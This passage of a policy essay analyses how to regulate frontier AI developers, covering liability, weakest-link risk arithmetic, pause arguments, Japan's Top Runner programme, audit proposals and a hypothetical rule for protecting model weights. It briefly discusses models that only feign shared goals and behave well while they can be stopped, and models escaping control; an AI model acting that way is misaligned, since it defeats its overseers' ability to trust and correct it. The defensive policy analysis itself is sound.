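The first argument against choice is that, under most frameworks, the developer's executives decide how much risk is acceptable, while nearly everyone a catastrophe would harm is outside the company. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies carried on as usual. The definition of catastrophe covered more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harms of similar gravity, so these are not all forecasts of mass death. The study notes that airlines and drug companies also endanger people who have no say in their decisions, but that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability protect the public in those industries.

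A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developers too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But executives and investors receive a much larger share of the profits than the public does, so they might reasonably accept a risk that most people would refuse. They may also underestimate the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds overconfidence common in young industries with many start-ups. If five developers estimate the danger of the same experiment and four decide against it, the one that goes ahead is the one with the most optimistic estimate, which is quite possibly also the least accurate.

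Liability is supposed to correct this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why liability deters too little when the harm exceeds what a company owns. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to fear a judgment of $100,000 than one of $30,000, because they lose everything either way. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on its safety. Friedman argues that no AI company could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe.

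Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. A safeguard that costs $0.8 billion a year would halve that chance. Under strict liability the developer pays whenever it causes harm, and under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take due care, which here means using the safeguard.

| Expected yearly cost, including the safeguard | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
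|---|---|---|
| To society as a whole | $10 billion | $5.8 billion |
| To the developer, under strict liability | $1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| To the developer, under a negligence rule | $1 billion | $0.8 billion |

Strict liability gives the developer no reason to buy a safeguard that is clearly worth having. The negligence rule does give it a reason, because a developer that takes due care escapes all liability. But a developer worth $300 billion would save only $0.6 billion, so it would not buy the safeguard under either rule.

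Under a negligence rule, someone must also decide what counts as due care. If a court accepted whatever the developer's own framework promised, the developer could lower its liability by promising less. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

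Companies that can't pay for a catastrophe have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily because, as Shavell points out, part of the premium would cover losses they would never have to bear. Requiring it could help, but insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer can't observe its precautions. Friedman proposes that other AI companies pay whatever the responsible one cannot, which would give them a reason to watch each other. Even so, the whole industry might struggle to pay for another pandemic.

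*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run. Developers know more about the risk than regulators do, which favours liability because it lets developers choose their own precautions. The next two points favour regulation, since no company could pay in full for a catastrophe and the victims of an engineered virus might never learn which model helped to make it. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both is generally best, because regulators know too little to set perfect rules and liability alone is too weak.

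### Learning without small accidents

Industries often become safer by studying accidents that could have been worse. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which led to safety improvements in the United States and later contributed to international standards. How much an industry can learn this way depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If there are 100, a developer with a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe will have about two near misses a year to learn from. If there is only one, the developer will wait 50 years on average for a near miss.

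Some AI dangers seem to give warnings. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 losses of control, which give engineers and regulators plenty of small failures to learn from. Other dangers may give little warning. The first group to succeed with an AI-designed virus could start a pandemic, and the police may never have connected its earlier failures with AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* also considers models that only appear to share their developers' goals. Such a model might behave well as long as people could stop it, so a good record would not prove it safe.

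Courts could try to make companies pay for a catastrophe before it happens. In a talk described in Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for risks too large to insure. If an AI system caused $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, a court could add $1 billion for the risk, which a large developer could pay. But such damages work only for catastrophes that resemble smaller, more common accidents. Companies could also respond by preventing the small accidents that cost them money without reducing the larger danger, which would leave the public with fewer warnings.

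### The sum, the weakest link and the best performer

How much one careless developer matters depends on how different parties' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three possibilities in 1983, which Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates with the defence of a city. If the inhabitants build one wall together, its strength depends on the sum of their work. If the wall varies in height, the city's safety depends on the weakest link, the wall's lowest point. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the city's safety depends on the best performer.

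The first three examples in the middle column below come from Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*.

| What decides the outcome | Example | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | The climate depends on total emissions | Many developers and governments build shared safety standards |
| The weakest link | Smallpox could have spread again from Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977 | A terrorist uses whichever model has the weakest safeguards |
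| The best performer | One country could deflect an asteroid for everyone | One laboratory finds a method that makes everyone's software safer |
| Mostly each party's own conduct | A badly run company mainly harms its own shareholders | An unreliable chatbot mainly harms its own customers |

Corporate governance belongs in the last row, which helps explain why comply or explain is tolerable there. If one supermarket chain ignores the code, investors can buy shares in another, although a large enough scandal can damage confidence in a whole market.

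In Varian's model, the three combinations create different incentives. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, the party that gains most relative to its costs makes all the effort and the others free-ride. When it depends on the weakest link, the party that gains least relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. If parties vary, adding more of them therefore tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable. For example, if each developer independently has a 10% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 41% with five developers and 88% with twenty.

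Laboratory results are more encouraging. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed that people free-ride least when the weakest link decides the outcome and most when the best performer does. In the weakest-link case, nobody can leave the work to others, because their own failure would spoil the result. But this helps only if everyone wants to avoid the bad outcome enough to do their share. A developer that considers AI catastrophes unrealistic will do little under any arrangement. Varian also shows that strict liability generally fails in weakest-link cases, while a legal standard of due care can work.

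### Five developers and one careless one

Suppose four careful developers each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 2% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe that year is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.98, or 97.6%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 2.4%.

| | Each careful developer | Fifth developer | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
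|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1% | 2% | 2.4% |
| The careful developers halve their risk | 0.05% | 2% | 2.2% |
| The fifth developer becomes as careful as the others | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| The careful developers become as careless as the fifth | 2% | 2% | 9.6% |

Improving the fifth developer helps about ten times as much as halving the risk of all the others. Even if the four careful developers closed down and nothing else changed, the total risk would still be 2%. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) similarly argues that even if OpenAI eliminated every risk from its own systems, another company could still release a dangerous one.

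The total risk is close to the sum of the five developers' risks, so this is not a pure weakest-link problem. A cut of 0.1 percentage points helps almost equally whoever makes it. The fifth developer matters most because it has far more risk to remove. The four careful developers have only 0.4 points of risk between them, so they can't offset the fifth's risk by reducing their own, as countries can offset a neighbour's emissions.

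*Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats the pure weakest link as an extreme and calls less extreme cases "weaker-link". The example is a weaker-link case if doubling a developer's safety effort halves its risk. Doubling effort then removes 1 point of risk at the fifth developer but only 0.05 points at each of the others.

The difference matters for competitor clauses. In a pure weakest-link problem, the careful developers could relax to the fifth developer's level without making anyone less safe. Here, relaxing to that level would quadruple the total risk, so a careful developer's safeguards are still useful even when a rival is careless.

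The independence assumption matters little at the start. If the careful developers failed only in years when the fifth also failed, the total would be 2%. If no two developers failed in the same year, it would be exactly 2.4%, barely more than with independent risks. The assumption matters more once all five are careful, when the total could be from 0.1% to 0.5%.

Independence between safeguards within a single company matters even more. Developers often combine several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose a careful developer has three, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail that year is 0.1%. But *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* warns that very different techniques can share the same weakness. If one weakness would defeat all three safeguards, the chance that they all fail is 10%,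 which makes the supposedly careful developer more dangerous than the careless one.

### Would a pause leave the field to careless developers?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because a careful developer that stops alone may leave development to careless ones. The example shows that this argument could be right. If one careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total risk falls only from 2.4% to 2.3%. That reduction disappears if the fifth developer's risk rises from 2% to about 2.1%. The more careful a developer is, the less its pause directly reduces risk, and the less its rivals' risk has to rise for the pause to increase the total.

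But the argument depends on several conditions, the first of which is that the developer really is careful. If its true risk is 1%, the fifth developer's risk would have to rise by about one percentage point before the pause did more harm than good. A developer that judges its own safety is likely to think its risk is low enough that pausing would do more harm than good.

The pause must also make the careless developer more dangerous. Suppose all five developers have equal market shares and their risk is proportional to how many people use their models. If the paused developer's customers spread evenly among the other four, each becomes a quarter larger and the total risk rises to 2.9%. But if risk depends only on how capable the models are, customers switching developers doesn't change the risk by itself, and the total stays at 2.3%. The first assumption is more plausible for misuse by customers,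 and the second for a model that escapes during testing.

The careless developer would also gain money, which it could spend on building more dangerous models, though it might spend some on safety. The Harris School of Public Policy describes a model of competition to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. In markets with few developers, giving them more resources may improve safety, because they can then work on safety as well as capability. The result is theoretical, and a developer that sees no danger may behave differently.

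Another condition is that the careless developer can keep advancing without the careful one. Bengio and colleagues found in 2025 that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and that each group borrowed techniques from the other. If the careless developer mostly copies the leaders, a pause by a leader could slow it too. The last condition is that the pause doesn't persuade other developers to stop or governments to act. Even if two other careful developers also paused, the direct benefit would be only about 0.3 points, so the pause would have to influence the fifth developer or the law to make a large difference.

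Nobody has good estimates for most of these effects. The argument is strongest when a developer would pause alone for a long time, outsiders have confirmed its safety, and most of its customers would move to a careless rival. It is much weaker against a rule that binds all five developers, since the careless one would also have to stop. It is also a reason for a developer to stay in business, but not to weaken its safeguards while doing so.

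### When the best performer protects everyone

A careful developer can also reduce the harm others cause. A leading model might find security flaws before criminals do, help design vaccines, or detect an attack in progress. Blomquist and colleagues place breakthroughs such as better ways of proving software correct in the best-performer category, because everyone can use them once someone finds them.

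In the example, a defence that stopped half of all catastrophes, whichever developer caused them, would reduce the total risk from 2.4% to 1.2%. That is a far larger reduction than the careful developers could achieve by improving only their own models. The defence would have to stop about 80% of catastrophes to reduce the risk as much as making the fifth developer careful would.

This is a serious argument for letting careful developers stay at the frontier, and it gives a developer more reason not to pause alone. But a defence protects people only once it is in use. One laboratory can find a flaw in hospital software, but every hospital then has to install the repair, and an attacker will look for one that hasn't. Vaccines take time to manufacture and distribute. Defences against hackers and viruses might also do little against a model that has escaped its developer's control. And the best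 model for finding flaws for companies to repair may be the best one for exploiting them, so its developer can do harm as well as good.

Incentives are also a problem. The experiments found the most free-riding when the best performer determines the outcome. Developers can sell some defences, so they have a reason to invest in them, but they will find it harder to profit from a safety technique that rivals can copy. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest too little in such work if they bear the cost and others share the benefit.

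### AI risks for which choice works better

Many AI risks look much less like a pandemic. Trout finds that market forces and liability together give companies good reasons to prevent small accidents and accidents that harm their own customers, but much weaker reasons to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. The table applies this distinction and the other concerns about catastrophic risk to five dangers.

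| Danger | Who suffers | Could the developer pay? | Are small accidents common? | Does the least careful developer largely decide the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a customer's files | The customer | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide | The user and their family | Usually | Yes, though "small" is the wrong word | No |
| Criminals use a model for fraud | Strangers | Usually, if victims can identify the model | Yes | Largely, because criminals can switch models |
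| A terrorist uses a model to make a virus | Strangers | No | Perhaps not | Largely, for the same reason |
| A model escapes human control | Possibly anyone | Not in the worst cases | Yes for some kinds, perhaps not for deception | It contributes the most, but every developer adds some |

Letting developers choose how to comply suits the first danger well, because business customers notice when an agent destroys their work and can demand compensation or change supplier. A regulator could let developers pick regular backups, a human check before each deletion, or a guarantee to pay for losses. If one developer chose badly, its own customers would suffer most, and other companies could learn from the mistake.

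Chatbots that harm vulnerable users are a harder case. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) describes lawsuits that seven families filed in November 2025, alleging that developers' chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Courts can examine what the chatbot wrote, and developers can afford to pay if they lose. But a person in crisis does not compare products carefully, so competition may not reward the safest one. Developers could still choose how to detect a crisis and get help, provided a minimum standard required every route to protect children and people at risk of suicide. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat proposed in October 2026 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, which would strengthen liability where it already works best.

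Fraud lies between the two extremes. Individual cases are small enough for a developer to pay for and frequent enough to study, but the victims are not the developer's customers, and criminals can switch to a weaker model. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-assisted fraud is well documented but that there is still limited systematic data on how common and serious it is. Better data would let regulators compare developers' methods and see whether stricter safeguards at one company reduce fraud or only move it elsewhere.

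California's definition of catastrophic risk covers harms ranging from just over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, which a leading developer could probably pay for, to pandemics, which nobody could pay for. Liability may therefore give developers a good reason to choose careful routes at the lower end of the range, but it cannot do so at the top.

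## Ways to keep choice without letting the weakest option win

Where liability cannot make developers careful, a regulator can still let them choose their methods if it controls how they choose. Older schemes offer several ways to do this, though a determined firm could get around any one of them if it were used alone.

### Minimums, and less choice where the danger is greater

A floor, such as the Basel output floor for banks, demands little extra from careful firms because they already exceed it, but it can exclude a good method that its drafters did not foresee. Firms can also comply with a vague floor without achieving its purpose. For example, if every route requires "a written security plan", some firms will write only two pages.

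The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set federal minimum requirements for AI developers' safety frameworks. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to issue the requirements and would have to review them at least once a year. The bill lists the subjects the requirements must address but not how strict they must be, so a timid official could issue requirements that do little more than name those subjects.

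Regulators can also allow less choice where the danger is greater. The bill does this by imposing greater duties on larger developers, based on their size over the previous three years.

| Developer | Main duties under the bill |
|---|---|
| Any that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish and follow a framework, with a yearly audit of whether it did |
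| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also pay for continuing outside assessment of whether its precautions are adequate |

Size is easy to check but an imperfect guide to danger. A company that spent $900 million on one very dangerous model would not need a framework. The official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to them. Duties based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely, but a developer could then escape the strictest duties by testing its model badly, so someone other than the developer would have to choose the tests.

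### Proving that another route is as safe

Regulators can also set a default and let a party depart from it only if the party proves that its own route is at least as safe. The American silica rule comes close, since an employer that rejects the listed dust controls must show by measurement that its workers' exposure is below the legal limit. The burden of proof matters because the evidence will often be inconclusive. When nobody can tell which route is safer, the default stays in force if the party has the burden, whereas a worse route may stay in use for years if the regulator has it.

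The regulator must first decide what to measure. Suppose the default way of protecting a model from theft stops 90% of outside hackers and 80% of dishonest employees, while a developer's alternative stops 99% and 75%. The alternative has a better average, 87% to 85%, but it leaves the model more exposed to employees. If employees make most of the attempts, it can be the worse choice. A sensible rule would require the alternative to work at least as well as the default against each kind of attacker.

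The developer knows its own system best, but it will be tempted to choose tests it expects to pass. The regulator should therefore choose the testers and the tests, and the developer can pay for them.

The hardest part is gaining enough confidence in an alternative. Suppose expert testers defeat the default in 10% of attempts, and the regulator wants a test that an alternative with the same failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing by luck. The alternative must then withstand 29 attempts in a row.

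| True failure rate of the alternative | Chance of surviving all 29 attempts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% |
| 10%, the same as the default | 5% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 1% | 75% |

An alternative exactly as good as the default will nearly always fail this test, and even one twice as good will usually fail. The regulator can make more allowance for bad luck by permitting some failures over a longer series, but that takes longer, and even 29 attempts take more than a year if each takes one team two weeks. The demanding version may still be right where a mistake could be catastrophic, as long as the default itself is sound.

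Developers could also cheat by repeating a test in secret and reporting only the best result. A developer that ran 20 series of 29 attempts on an alternative no better than the default would have a 62% chance of getting at least one perfect series. The regulator should count only tests it knew about in advance.

None of this works for catastrophes themselves, because a developer would need about 3,000 years without one to show with similar confidence that a method keeps the yearly risk below 0.1%. Regulators have to rely on substitutes, such as how often testers break in or how quickly staff notice. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Two methods that do equally well against hired testers could perform very differently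 against a foreign intelligence service.

### Approval before use and consent to weaken

A regulator that must approve a route before anyone uses it can stop a bad one before it causes harm, as with British offshore safety cases. But approval causes delay and requires a large expert staff. A firm can exploit a small staff by submitting more paperwork than they can read, or by changing the product after approval, as Boeing did with its flight-control program. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each audit finding should list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The same rule would also suit approvals and would partly address these problems.

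Under a bar on weakening, a firm can tighten its rule at any time but needs the regulator's consent to loosen it. Offshore operators already need the regulator's acceptance for important changes. The FRONTIER Act has no such bar. Like California's law, it would let a developer weaken its framework and then publish a justification within 30 days.

This tool has a serious drawback, because firms that cannot easily weaken their commitments later will promise less at the start, as people did in the laboratory games. A floor helps by limiting how low they can start. The regulator could also let a firm try a stricter safeguard for a fixed period, such as a year, without making it permanent. Firms will be tempted to describe a weakening as a clarification, so the regulator has to compare what the two versions allow.

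### Japan's Top Runner programme

Regulators can also remove options that perform badly, as American banking regulators propose to do with the largest banks' own credit risk models. Firms that used the option well lose it too, and every firm that wants to keep it has a reason to hide failures. A regulator therefore needs reports of near misses. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt.

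Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in the late 1990s, bases each future standard on the best product on sale when the standard is set. This removes poor performers without waiting for them to fail. *Japan's Top Runner Programme* counts 23 product categories in 2014, including home appliances and vehicles.

The standard can go beyond the best existing product. According to the IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*, the 2010 standards for small room air conditioners were 3 to 4% better than the best models of 2005, because a committee had judged this feasible. Not every product has to comply, since the IEA's *Top Runner Programme* explains that each manufacturer or importer has to reach the standard on a weighted average of what it sells in a category. If the standard is 100 units of electricity, a company can sell 600 machines that use 90 and 400 that use 115. This leaves companies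 a good deal of choice while still raising the average efficiency of what they sell.

The official results are strong, though the targets may have been easy, as with the early television figures. bigEE, an information service on energy efficiency, cites Japanese government figures for 13 product groups. Efficiency improved by 48% between the base year and the target year, while the government had expected 35%. UN DESA's *Top Runner Program* reports that manufacturers met or exceeded the required efficiency for all 21 products then covered. *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS* (Siderius and Nakagami, 2012) compared the programme with the European Union's product standards and found that both contributed significantly to their governments' energy targets.

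The programme also creates the ratchet effect that Amano and Ohashi found among television makers. A company with an exceptionally efficient air conditioner might delay launching it until the regulator has surveyed the market, giving up a few months' sales to get an easier standard for years.

Several features of the programme discourage companies from hiding their best products. The committee considers what is technically possible, so keeping the best product off the market does not guarantee an easy standard. If a rival launches an equally good product, the company has lost sales for nothing. Other features encourage sales of efficient products. Labels show customers which products meet the standard, and bigEE describes an "eco-point" scheme that rewarded people for buying three types of efficient appliance, as well as awards for retailers that promoted them. Judging by the television makers,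 these features reduced the problem but did not solve it.

An AI regulator could copy the basic idea by turning the best existing practices, which make up SaferAI's peer ceiling, into the next minimum. It should not copy the averaging, because a thief needs only one badly protected model. Developers hiding their best practices would probably be a bigger problem too, since there are few leading developers and each would have more influence over the standard. To reduce the incentive to hide, the regulator could base the minimum on the second-best developer. The leader could then improve without raising its own future requirement, although standards would rise more slowly.

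### Proposals for auditing AI developers

An independent auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework, or whether the framework was good enough. A developer with a weak framework could easily pass the first kind of audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when its governor signed a law in July 2026. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have a yearly compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

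The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a compliance audit, and very large ones to also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That is a loose standard for a valuable model. If a developer claimed benefits of $200 billion a year, a 2% yearly chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe would pass, because the expected loss is $100 billion a year.

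*Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed proposal, would have auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and would apply to frontier AI generally. The leading companies would soon move to the next level, where auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. Only the highest level would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models and might benefit from more demand for audits.

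Auditors also have a reason to please the company that pays them. The FRONTIER Act would ban payments that depend on the result and require the verification organisation to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. But developers would still choose their auditors, who would want to be hired again. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026), introduced on 7 December, would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers. Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but add a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation.

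California already has a voluntary scheme. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). An early version of SB 813 would have protected developers of certified models from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and that both the state's Chamber of Commerce and its Consumer Attorneys opposed the bill. By August 2026, the bill offered developers much less, making an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit.

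The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, still opposed the bill. It argued that auditing methods are too immature for the state to start approving auditors, and that doing so could favour particular methods too early. It also objected that the bill set few minimum qualifications for auditors, and that companies might feel forced to buy "voluntary" audits to protect themselves in court. It preferred companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems.

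The objection about qualifications is strong, because an official label on a bad auditor could mislead everyone. The argument that audits are premature is weaker, since methods are unlikely to mature if nobody uses them. Self-assessment would also make the company its own judge again. The FRONTIER Act addresses the danger of freezing poor methods more directly, by requiring the government to revoke a verification organisation's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. An organisation could also lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

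There may also be too few auditors. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to obtain an adequacy assessment would begin only after the government had licensed an organisation with room for new clients, so it would never begin if none qualified.

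Cost matters most for smaller developers. A $5 million audit would take 1% of annual revenue at a company earning $500 million, but 0.025% at one earning $20 billion. Secrecy is a concern for every developer, because an auditor who knows how a company protects its models is a useful target for spies. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict copying and note-taking during compliance audits and make auditors work on the premises. Because a developer could abuse such restrictions to obstruct the work, the bill would require security measures in adequacy assessments to be narrowly tailored, and the report would have to describe any serious limit on access.

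OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, including the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill may appeal to developers partly because it would replace state rules. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, so the Illinois audit requirement could be eliminated before the first audit takes place. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups also asked the Senate for mandatory audits in September, but they wanted the government to set the safety standards and the states to remain free to go further.

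### A rule for protecting model weights

The theft of a dangerous model's weights is hard to undo, because the thief can remove the safeguards and share copies. The hypothetical rule below combines most of these tools. It applies to any model if testers chosen by the regulator find that the model could significantly help a novice make a known biological weapon.

| Part | What the rule requires | How a developer could try to weaken it |
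|---|---|---|
| Floor | Two people must approve any copying of the weights, whichever route the developer chooses | Let a manager approve requests and order a subordinate to do the same |
| Default | A limit of 2 gigabytes a day on data leaving the machines that hold the weights, apart from filtered answers to users | Apply the limit separately to each data centre |
| Permitted alternative | Any method that protects at least as well against outside hackers, employees and suppliers | Claim that it protects better on average |
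| Proof | 29 attempted thefts without a success for each kind of attacker, by testers the regulator chooses | Rehearse in secret, or forbid the testers to use realistic tricks |
| Judge | The regulator, with the default in force until it decides | Submit thousands of pages and complain about the delay |
| Revision | The developer can tighten its method at once but needs consent to loosen it; approval expires after two years or after a major change | Call a loosening a clarification, or divide it into small steps |

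If a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, a thief limited to 2 gigabytes a day would need 1,000 days to copy them. But if the developer kept copies in 50 data centres, each with its own 2-gigabyte limit, a thief with access to all of them could take a different part from each and finish in 20 days. The limit must therefore apply to the total copied from all the data centres. It must also cover smaller models derived from the original, since a model a tenth of the size might be almost as dangerous and take only 100 days to steal.

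Small changes can add up in the same way. If a developer raised the limit by 20% ten times, the time needed to copy the weights would fall from 1,000 days to about 160. The regulator should compare each proposal with the method it first approved, or with a stricter one that has since replaced it, as well as with the latest version.

The other loopholes also need specific fixes. The two people who approve copying should report to different managers. Testers should be free to deceive staff, as real thieves would, within limits the regulator sets. The regulator should be able to reject an unreadable application without studying every page. A developer that discovers a flaw in the default should be able to switch to a safer method immediately and seek approval afterwards.

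Testing an alternative against three kinds of attacker would take 87 attempts, which would be expensive, so many developers would probably accept the default. The rule would also prevent a developer from offering such a model for download, a business strategy that several companies rely on. The testers might never be as skilled or as patient as a foreign intelligence service, so the regulator might need its own country's intelligence agencies to carry out some of the attempts.
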